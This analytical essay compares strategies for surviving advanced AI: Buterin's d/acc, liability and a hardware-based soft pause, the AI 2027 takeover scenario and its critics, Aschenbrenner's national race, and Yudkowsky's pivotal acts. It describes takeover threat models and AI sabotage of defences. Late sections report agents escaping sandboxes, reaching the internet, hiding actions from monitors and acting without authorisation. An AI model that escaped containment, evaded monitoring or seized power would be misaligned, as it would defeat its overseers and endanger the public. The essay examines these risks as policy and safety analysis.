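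This is close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress across the board. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode posted in April, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic and the best-known advocate of e/acc. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source affects who benefits. In writing, Buterin supports steering with examples such as solar panels. He argues that they became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led governments and companies to pay for the research, and that the market alone would not have achieved this. A month after the debate, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discussed the same aim under a new name, "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep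 people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

Defence without decentralisation leads to plans in which a trusted authority keeps everyone safe. Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance is an extreme example, and Buterin sees milder ones, such as vaccine makers who resist public scrutiny of their products. If the authority makes a mistake or turns bad, nobody else has the means to correct it.

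Those who drop "acceleration" try to slow technology down in general. He thinks this approach is unstable and sacrifices large benefits. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century, where the dips from both world wars are small beside the long rise from better food, sanitation and medicine. Air filters and fast vaccines are also technology, so a general slowdown would delay the defences along with the dangers.

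Buterin doubts that many competing AIs will keep each other in check. Ethereum's developers had to work to stop any single program from running most of the network, and brought the most popular one's share down from above 70% to under 45%. He thinks a superintelligent AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of the others too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. Since he also believes that someone will eventually build superintelligence, he hopes that in the long run humans will merge with it, first through tools that work closely with their users, then through brain implants, and perhaps one day by uploading their minds to computers.

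### If superintelligence arrives first

Buterin writes in *d/acc* that the best objection to his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that we could build all these defences if we had fifty years before strong AI. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous kind.

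He accepts this and asks what regulation he would support if superintelligence were five years away. He is wary of rules based on training costs. A Californian bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training an excellent model for $6 million. Ordinary rules would also probably exempt the military, which he thinks is the most likely source of a disaster.

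#### Liability

Buterin's first choice is to let victims sue. He would start by making an AI's users liable, because they decide what it does. A user who has to pay for the damage will want an AI that does only what he asks, which gives companies a reason to build AIs like that instead of ones that act on their own. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept making the companies that build models or run them for customers liable.

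His most original suggestion is to make people liable for equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a laboratory's computers and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would owe damages. Every owner of a dangerous machine would then have a reason to secure it, and no regulator would have to work out how. The rule would be hard on a small hospital that followed all the usual advice and was still hacked by a much cleverer attacker, though courts could allow for that.

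Liability works well for frequent, moderate harm. It helps much less with a disaster that bankrupts everyone responsible, and not at all with one that leaves no courts. Buterin concedes that it doesn't apply to militaries either.

#### The soft pause

If liability proves too weak, Buterin would support temporarily cutting the world's computing power by 90–99%. He thinks a year in which everyone treated the danger like a war could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

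Manufacturers would fit every industrial AI chip with a small piece of trusted hardware. The chip would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. Any one body could start a pause by stopping its signatures. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin adds that nobody would want a laptop that had to go online once a week for permission to work, which should discourage governments from extending the scheme.

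Buterin expects capabilities to spread to laptops, while his emergency brake works only on big industrial machines. These positions are compatible because the brake is for new systems at the frontier, which will probably go on needing huge numbers of those machines. A pause would do nothing about a hacking model that criminals had already downloaded, and he doesn't claim that it would.

The length of the pause also makes sense. At Anson Ho's rough rate of 10× a year, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in compute after one year and a 99% cut after two. Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, because researchers need compute for their experiments. The effect of such a cut would therefore probably last at least one or two years, roughly, but a scheme meant to last twenty years would be hopeless.

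Timing is a bigger problem. Chips sold before the scheme began wouldn't have the special hardware. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year. Two years after the scheme starts, the old chips would still make up a ninth of the total, so a pause could stop at most 89% of it. Reaching 99% would take a little over four years. With five years to go, governments would have to agree on the scheme almost immediately, long before the warning signs that might persuade them appeared.

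Cheating would also be a problem, for the same reason that Buterin gives against restraint in general. A country that secretly made ordinary chips would gain most during a pause, when its rivals' machines had stopped. He proposes random inspections, which might catch a large factory or data centre within two years, partly because few companies can make advanced chips. He doubts only that restraint can work for ever, so he can consistently support a short pause.

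The scheme also creates a central power, which he says less about. All three signatures are necessary, so any one of the three bodies could switch off nearly all the world's AI hardware by withholding its signature. If banks and hospitals depended on that hardware by then, the threat alone would give whoever controlled the body a lot of leverage. But the signers could only stop everyone at once. They couldn't use the machines themselves or lend them to an ally, which makes them much less dangerous than a government with the only superintelligence.

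### The argument over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, American leaders trust an AI that is secretly misaligned. By mid-2030 a single AI called Consensus-1 controls the world. It infects almost everyone with a dozen quietly spreading diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

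Buterin replied that July. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* with his own objections, and several other researchers joined in. Buterin's main complaint is that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Even its bad ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with that sort of medicine should be hard to kill with a virus.

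He estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, and he gives the overall range as 10 to 20 or more. He says this would be enough to stop even measles, which is true near the top of his range, but measles would still spread after a tenfold cut. Constant genetic sequencing of the environment should also reveal a disease that is spreading unnoticed before it reaches everyone. He argues that an AI that already has a comfortable position may decide not to risk an attack that might partly fail, though he doesn't promise a clear human victory.

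He is most optimistic about cybersecurity, though he knows that most experts disagree. If only attackers have a superhuman bug-finder, they will find lots of bugs. But once software developers have one too, they can run it before each release, and eventually there should be almost nothing left to find in the programs that matter most. He supports this with a falling trend in bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile, which is weak evidence. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs can't write secure code, they aren't nearly as powerful as the *AI 2027* scenario assumes.

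He treats persuasion the same way. A person facing a superhuman persuader alone would probably lose, so he wants people to have their own AI, running on their own device, that warns them about manipulation. Politicians and officials need it first, and many of them already consult several AIs.

All of this assumes that defenders have a good AI, and his critics disputed that assumption. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one coalition. People would be asking the attackers to build their air filters and check their code, and the attackers could quietly do a bad job. Kokotajlo thinks no rival company would have a slightly weaker but trustworthy AI. He expects a six-month lead to be too large to resist, and thinks properly aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months.

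Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful. He argued that building physical infrastructure takes years, so being six months behind in AI may not matter much. To catch sabotage, he suggested that a company ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the AI missed a great idea that the humans found, that would be some evidence that the AI was sabotaging the work. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and that OpenAI isn't making most of them, but people can't agree on whether that is sinister or merely disappointing. He expects the same arguments about a disloyal AI.

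Yudkowsky hadn't read Buterin's essay when he commented, but his question applies to it. If defensive AI can be expected to stay ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why didn't someone build it beforehand? Such an AI seems technically feasible, but he argues that people often don't build feasible defences even when the harm is already visible.

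Kokotajlo and Demski seem right about the scenario as written. Buterin wants defences that work even if good AIs aren't in charge, but the defences in his reply still require a good AI that is not far behind the best one and whose owners are free to use it. The speed at which AI spreads therefore matters to his argument not only because spread creates the danger, but also because it gives defenders their tools. Open models currently lag by four to eight months, which is uncomfortably close to the six months that Kokotajlo thinks would be fatal. A lag of that length would also matter much more if AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

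Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on several points. Kokotajlo accepts that opposing open-source AI is riskier if Buterin is right about the value of having several capable parties. He doesn't think building one dominant AI is the only way forward, and he would prefer international control of AGI development. Buterin says superintelligence would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the best way to slow its development.

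They differ over his slogan that we should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Kokotajlo replies that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the strongest AIs have to be trustworthy.

### Is central power the wrong thing to fear?

Buterin also discussed d/acc in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The interview led Seth Herd to write *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*. Herd admits that he hadn't understood how much opposition to AI regulation comes from fear of centralised power. He says he now takes this fear more seriously, but he thinks that spreading AGI widely to avoid centralised power would probably end in disaster.

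If a hundred governments, companies and rich individuals each had an AGI that obeyed them, each would want to make its AGI smarter, if only because the others might, and to have at least a plan for building weapons quickly. Mutual deterrence works when victims know who attacked them, but a clever attacker could hide or frame a rival. A single owner could also end the peace by deciding to seize control before somebody else does. Herd doubts that such a world would last more than a few years. He lists three ways out: giving an obedient AGI to a sufficiently trustworthy authority, releasing one with good values of its own, or persuading everyone to stop.

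All hundred AGIs in this example do what their owners want. If some were misaligned, things would be worse, and every extra project is another chance to get alignment wrong. Someone who worries mainly about tyrants might welcome the extra projects and overlook this risk.

The best reply is that putting all the power in one place doesn't make an AI more likely to be aligned, and it leaves nobody able to resist if it isn't. Buterin says this directly in his response to *AI 2027*, and Davidson concludes that we should be wary of merging all AGI projects into one. Buterin also never relied on a hundred AGIs balancing each other, and he designed his soft pause for when an AI starts to look dangerous.

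A toy calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose each AGI project has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned system. With a single project, the risk of disaster is 30%. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance that all three are is 0.3³, or about 3%. Three projects are therefore more than twice as dangerous as one if a single misaligned AI is enough to destroy everyone, but about ten times safer if a single aligned AI is enough to protect everyone.

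The 3% figure is too optimistic, because the projects wouldn't be independent. Demski notes that companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so if one gets alignment wrong, the others probably will too. That weakens Buterin's case for several projects, but the case for a single project still fails unless a misaligned AI could overpower the good AIs and whatever defences people had built by then.

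## The case for winning a national race

Aschenbrenner wants many of the same defences as Buterin, but wants a government to build them. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argues that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence well ahead of China, use it to protect themselves, and then get everyone else to accept limits on the technology. He had recently worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had some financial interest in people taking his forecasts seriously.

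### Why a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion. He thinks that once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a hundred million copies could make ten years of progress in one year. The resulting superintelligences would also work on weapons, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

He illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no more soldiers or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

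If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary military progress. A gap like the one in the Gulf War would then take two or three years to open, which roughly fits Aschenbrenner's estimate of one to three. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years of ordinary progress, which rarely decides a war.

He thinks a lead of months might be enough anyway, but for a different reason. Those months could be the difference between AI about as capable as people and AI far more capable, and the first superintelligences might disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. This argument is more speculative because it depends on how suddenly AI improves and how vulnerable military computers are.

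China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq didn't. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome them. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. But in his example of good missile defence, the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of the 300 missiles Iran fired at Israel. That still lets about three through, and the prospect of three nuclear explosions would deter most governments. The leader would need a nearly perfect defence and would have to trust it without having tried it in a nuclear war.

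### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing what it can't invent.

In 2024, Huawei's best AI chip gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Leopold Aschenbrenner didn't think this would hold China back much. Manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5% of the price Nvidia charges, and Nvidia-type chips make up only 50–60% of the cost of a data centre, so even a large increase in manufacturing costs would raise the total by much less. He expected electricity to be the main constraint. The trillion-dollar cluster he envisaged would need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has altogether.

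He did expect American companies to have much better algorithms, worth as much as having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips had raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. But someone could explain the key ideas in an hour-long phone call, and thousands of barely vetted people at the American companies knew the most important secrets.

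It would be worse if China stole the weights of a model that could automate AI research, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind.

Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will spread is therefore conditional. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another of the essays, he predicts that superintelligence will reach China, North Korea and many other dangerous governments unless the laboratories become far more secure. He thinks they can become that secure. Employees of some trading firms could destroy their employer's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet those firms keep their secrets. He guesses that only dozens of people need to know the details of any one algorithmic breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor all of them.

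Protecting weights from the best intelligence agencies would take much more. He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and as much physical security as a military base. One security expert he cites estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private company's crash programme to secure them, and that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

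He therefore thinks that publishing a superintelligence would give it to China and to every terrorist group, but he expects models a couple of years behind the frontier to remain open and to spread the benefits widely.

### Why an early treaty would fail

Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that both countries would agree to slow down once they understood the danger. He argues that by the time both governments took the risks that seriously, they would also know that being months behind could mean being behind for ever. Each would be tempted to cheat on the agreement and race ahead before the other could respond.

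He compares reducing nuclear arsenals with abolishing them. The arms control agreements of the 1980s made large cuts but left each side with thousands of weapons. A country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little, because the other could still destroy it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since a cheat with only a few bombs could threaten everyone. He also cites the naval limits that the great powers agreed after the First World War as a case where disarmament during rapid technological change reduced stability.

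The agreement is stable only if the other side can notice cheating and respond before the cheat builds a winning lead. In the 1980s, building that lead would have taken many years. If Aschenbrenner is right about AI, it might take a few months.

But d might also be short if the cheat needs a 100-gigawatt data centre, which nobody could hide. The best reply is that a government might not have to build anything to cheat, because it could quietly switch chips from serving customers to automated AI research. Aschenbrenner expects companies to have even more chips serving customers than training models.

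This makes his argument strong against a treaty that countries sign just before superintelligence, when they already have all the data centres they need, but much weaker against one that stops them from building those data centres. He seems to allow for this, since he says the instability applies at least in the early phase around superintelligence. His argument is a reason to negotiate sooner as well as to expect a later treaty to fail.

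### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken, rather than to race as fast as possible.

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he explains why it might need to. AI companies shape a model's behaviour partly by having people rate its answers. This stops working when people can't judge them. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a backdoor. He thinks researchers can probably align the first slightly superhuman systems, then use them to work out how to align their successors. But during an intelligence explosion, AI could go from being checkable by people to being beyond their ability to check in less than a year.

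If the warning signs are ambiguous, the leader might want another six months for safety research. A leader two years ahead would still have an 18-month lead after that pause, but one only two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause. This is why he thinks the length of the lead matters so much for safety.

The leader would also use the time to build defences. *IV. The Project*, which predicts a government-led programme to develop superintelligence, makes this the programme's first priority. Superintelligence would protect infrastructure from hackers, develop countermeasures to engineered diseases and to drones that could destroy America's nuclear forces, and shut down rogue AIs produced by careless projects elsewhere. Unlike the defences Buterin wants, these would depend on who was in charge.

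Aschenbrenner thinks an elected government is safer than the alternative, a chief executive with a private superintelligence. American institutions have controlled a very powerful army for a long time, partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. Yet he warns, as Buterin does, that robot soldiers would obey any order. He has a dictator in mind, but an American president with a robot army would have the same power. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the programme's senior officials and that allies should share in it. Both measures would help, but neither would replace the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders.

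Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and others a deal. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a US promise not to interfere in their affairs.

Aschenbrenner says this is how America dealt with nuclear weapons, and that it is the only approach shown to work. The history doesn't fit that claim very well. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and the two rivals negotiated much of it because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. He could reply that America's early nuclear lead was far smaller than the one he has in mind, and that a bigger lead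 would have produced a better answer in 1946, but the main precedent for his regime is still a bargain between rivals who could destroy each other.

He also says little about how long the regime would last. As superintelligence became cheaper to build, the United States would face Toner's problem of having to monitor ever smaller projects, unless its defences had already made those projects harmless.

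### How long a lead is realistic

Aschenbrenner wants a much longer lead than America has. Open models, many of them Chinese, trail by about four to eight months, and China's unpublished models may be closer.

He could say that the gap is small because the companies never secured their secrets. He estimates that those secrets are worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. At Anson Ho's rough rate of algorithmic progress, about 10× a year, that would be a lead of one to two years. A two-year lead is therefore possible, but only if the secrets are worth the full 100-fold increase and almost none of them leak.

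AI companies are far from that level of secrecy. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where stopping the most capable governments takes level 5. It says that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. A five-year programme started now would end in about 2031, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030.

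Security would also slow the companies down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that measures good enough to stop a state would slow safety and capabilities research a lot. Aschenbrenner replies that it is better to move at 90% speed and keep the results than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. That seems right for a 10% slowdown, which would set the companies back half a year over five years. A 30% slowdown would set them back a year and a half, which is most of the lead he wants to protect.

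Spying is a real problem. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go, though he didn't say a foreign government was behind it.

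Chips could give America a longer lead than algorithms do. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Such a lead would matter more in an intelligence explosion than it does now, because a country's chip supply would limit how many automated researchers it could run. But Bessent said this while defending his government's export controls.

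### His forecasts and the events of 2026

Aschenbrenner wrote in *V. Parting Thoughts* that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. His technical forecasts have been fairly accurate. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with predicting models that reason at length before answering, which didn't exist at the time. He also expected AI to master a hard graduate-level science test within a generation or two of models. The best score he could cite was 60%, and by May 2026 one of Google's models had reached 94.3%. Neither success is much evidence about whether AI can automate research by 2027 or 2028. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI that soon relied on assumptions needing more scrutiny.

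The political forecast was that a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, would alarm Washington in 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a national project, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the most important researchers would move to a secure site.

Something like the demonstration happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act by themselves on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In late September the leading AI companies signed a set of safety principles at the White House. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director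 Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force with 120 days to write a report, though it sounds like the start of Aschenbrenner's project. Its members include the defence secretary, and one of its vice chairs is the Pentagon official in charge of research. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says it will look at whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts by AI to get around safeguards. Clayton wants the public to see the government as a "cop on the beat". So national security officials have become involved roughly when Aschenbrenner said they would, but as regulators of private companies. The companies remain separate and their chief executives are still in charge, though Aschenbrenner's prediction that this will change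 runs until 2028.

In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. The steps in September and October didn't create such a programme.

Relations with China have gone a little better than he expected. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would begin talks by November. They planned to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should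 start without human involvement.

None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout, because neither country gave up any ability to build more powerful AI, and failing to report an incident wouldn't win either of them a war. The promise about military decisions is a harder test. He predicted in 2024 that people would say a human would always be in the loop and then abandon the idea, since an army that kept to it would lose to one that didn't. The promise was made in peacetime, so we can't tell from it whether he was wrong.

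Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported. According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump said the next day that he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet discussed it with his advisers. Aschenbrenner had also wanted the clusters built in America.

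### Does racing create the danger?

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's way of describing a dangerous world makes that world more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to human survival. Sears thought they failed because they kept treating those threats as matters of national defence, which led to military build-ups and deterrence, when they could have treated them as dangers to humanity as a whole.

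This could happen with AI. If American officials say that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, Chinese officials will conclude that they must not come second. Each side will then see the other's preparations as evidence that its fears were justified.

Aschenbrenner would reply that China's leaders will recognise AI's importance without reading about it in an American essay, because they can see AI companies' revenues and the size of their data centres. This is surely true, but seeing that a rival has a successful industry is a much weaker reason to start a crash programme than learning that the rival intends to use that industry to dictate terms to China.

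Export controls are a small example. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy, because they were trying to build their own. If they succeed, America will lose one of its main ways of slowing them down. But the controls may well have delayed China more than they have motivated it, and Chinese companies would probably have wanted their own chips anyway.

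The events in Shenzhen also give some reason to doubt that democracies are the ones who would use a lead for safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global rules while Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. A country that is behind has an interest in asking the leader to slow down, so Xi's call isn't strong evidence of good intentions. But China's government was at least willing to talk about the subject.

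### Would the leader slow down?

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety. That has changed somewhat. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic said in a post that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

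These pauses are short compared with the six-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example. Eleven days is between 5% and 9% of a lead of four to eight months, while six months would use up most or all of it. The pauses also followed specific failures that engineers could find and fix. Aschenbrenner worries more about a case where the measurements look fine, nobody quite understands the system, and stopping would mean giving up months because of a suspicion.

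A single company has even less time to spare than the country does, because its nearest rivals are other American companies. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a national project. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that. Neither company promised to slow down alone, which would lose it much more time than working with evaluators.

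A government could make all the companies slow down together, but it might not want to. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who sees the lead as a national achievement will find it hard to give any of it up. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the same people to believe that the lead is worth almost any effort to gain, and then to give up a quarter of it because some researchers are uneasy.

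The plan also works only if they can control what they have built. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. At Anthropic, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

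Aschenbrenner predicted much of this. He expected companies to train agents by trial and error on long tasks, and some of those agents to learn to lie, hack or escape because doing so worked. He also warned that the companies weren't on track to isolate their most capable systems from the internet. OpenAI blocked internet access only after the September incident.

The same events also support a more hopeful reading. The failures were mostly limited, and OpenAI noticed at least some of them quickly and used a pause to find and fix others before it resumed training on 1 October. That pause is a small version of what Aschenbrenner means by spending a lead. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs, and today's agents are much easier to catch than a superintelligence would be.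 The leader would not hold the decisive advantage if it couldn't control its superintelligence.

### What a losing rival would do

China might sabotage a US national project rather than wait to lose the race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that such a project would be exposed to sabotage through its supply chain. If it relied on existing suppliers, it could end up with hidden Chinese devices inside its data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years. Good security against theft wouldn't necessarily prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to get anything out of the data centre.

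Aschenbrenner accepts that both sides will have strong reasons to strike first. He expects a limited period in which a rival can see that it is losing but can still destroy the leader's data centres. He would harden the data centres against attack and offer China a deal, partly to persuade it that it has a better option than attacking. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

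It isn't clear why China would believe the offer. The United States would be making it when it was about to gain the power to ignore any promise, and a later president might not feel bound by it. The United States could make the promise more credible by giving other countries some control over the project before winning the race, for instance by letting their inspectors into the data centres. That would require something close to the early agreement Aschenbrenner calls fanciful.

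A longer lead makes this problem worse in one respect. Chinese leaders would have much longer to consider their response if America were two years ahead than if it were two months ahead, when they might not realise that they were losing until it was too late to act.

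## The case for pivotal acts and enforced bans

Aschenbrenner's leader would use its superintelligence to build defences and then offer its rivals a deal. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because defences won't hold against an unaligned superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he argues that such a system would beat humanity so quickly that people might not notice a conflict. Aligning the first AGI would therefore not be enough, because everybody would still die if a careless company built an unaligned one six months later.

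His example of a careless company was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he thought openly disdained talk of safety. People often suggested to him that AI would be safe if developers used it only for some harmless purpose. He replied that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook from destroying the world. He concluded that the first project has to use its AGI to stop other projects while it still has few or no competitors.

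### What counts as a pivotal act

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes a strict definition, under which a pivotal act must make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky and his colleagues kept the term narrow because people would be tempted to apply it to any useful work. A better test for dishonest models, for example, might help a little, but it wouldn't be a pivotal act because many companies could still build something lethal.

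An act can count as pivotal without solving alignment itself. Suppose an AI could copy fifty researchers into a computer and run them 10,000 times faster. They would get about 800 years to work on alignment for every month outside. They might still fail, but their chances would be far better than those of fifty people racing against everybody else.

Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" as an example to indicate how powerful an AI must be to carry out a pivotal act. He says that every pivotal act he knows of is too extreme to discuss politely, so he picked one that he could honestly say he doesn't advocate and that needs slightly more power than the real one would. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether they would work on an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many clever proposals fail, either because they only work on weaker AIs or because they give no reason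 to think that an AI this powerful would be easy to align.

Melting the GPUs may take less power than a real pivotal act would. In the comments on Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), which opposes such plans, a reader asked what the company would do afterwards, since every government would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would be pivotal only if something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested tiny, hard-to-remove machines that keep destroying GPUs, or propaganda good enough to keep governments from objecting, though he didn't claim that either was realistic. The reader thought that any real pivotal act would more or less require the company to become a world government. That seems right, at least for acts that work by stopping other people. The company would have to keep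 the world under control for as long as the danger lasted, which is much harder than a single act of sabotage.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks a weak AI can't do it

*AGI Ruin* argues that no pivotal act can be carried out with an AI weak enough to be safe by default. People can't stop all the dangerous projects today, because those who run them don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to force them. An AI that changed this would have to work out something that people can't work out for themselves, so it would be too capable to be safe by default. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps working.

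Training makes this harder. Developers usually teach an AI a difficult task by letting it fail many times, but they couldn't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice. The AI would have to learn on safe tasks and then behave well on a dangerous one it had never tried. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for behaving well, and would accept an AI that carried out the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

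The argument doesn't justify its step from "people can't do this" to "only a superhuman AI can". The main reason governments haven't stopped AI development is that they don't want to. They could make it much harder, since a handful of them control the supply of advanced chips. A fairly weak AI might make inspections cheaper for them, or frighten them. Yudkowsky would say that frightened governments still wouldn't act in time. He may be right, but that is a prediction about politics, which the difficulty of the engineering doesn't settle.

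Other critics dislike the search for a single heroic act. Nuclear power plants, for example, are safe almost entirely because engineers have added many overlapping protections. Defenders of the term "pivotal act" answer that many small measures may still leave the world in danger, so somebody has to ask whether those measures would together end the danger. Both points seem fair. The second is a reason to want a plan that would end the danger, but one company need not carry it out.

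### If alignment succeeds

Yudkowsky expects most projects to fail at alignment. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that they succeed, but the scenario he describes still ends in disaster.

Herd expects the first AGIs to do what their owners tell them, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and he thinks obedience is easier to build than good values. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to melt GPUs with tiny robots. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. This plan might fail or start a nuclear war, so they might well decide not to try. More and more people would then own an AGI that could improve itself, until one of them ordered theirs to hide, build up its intelligence and its factories, and take over.

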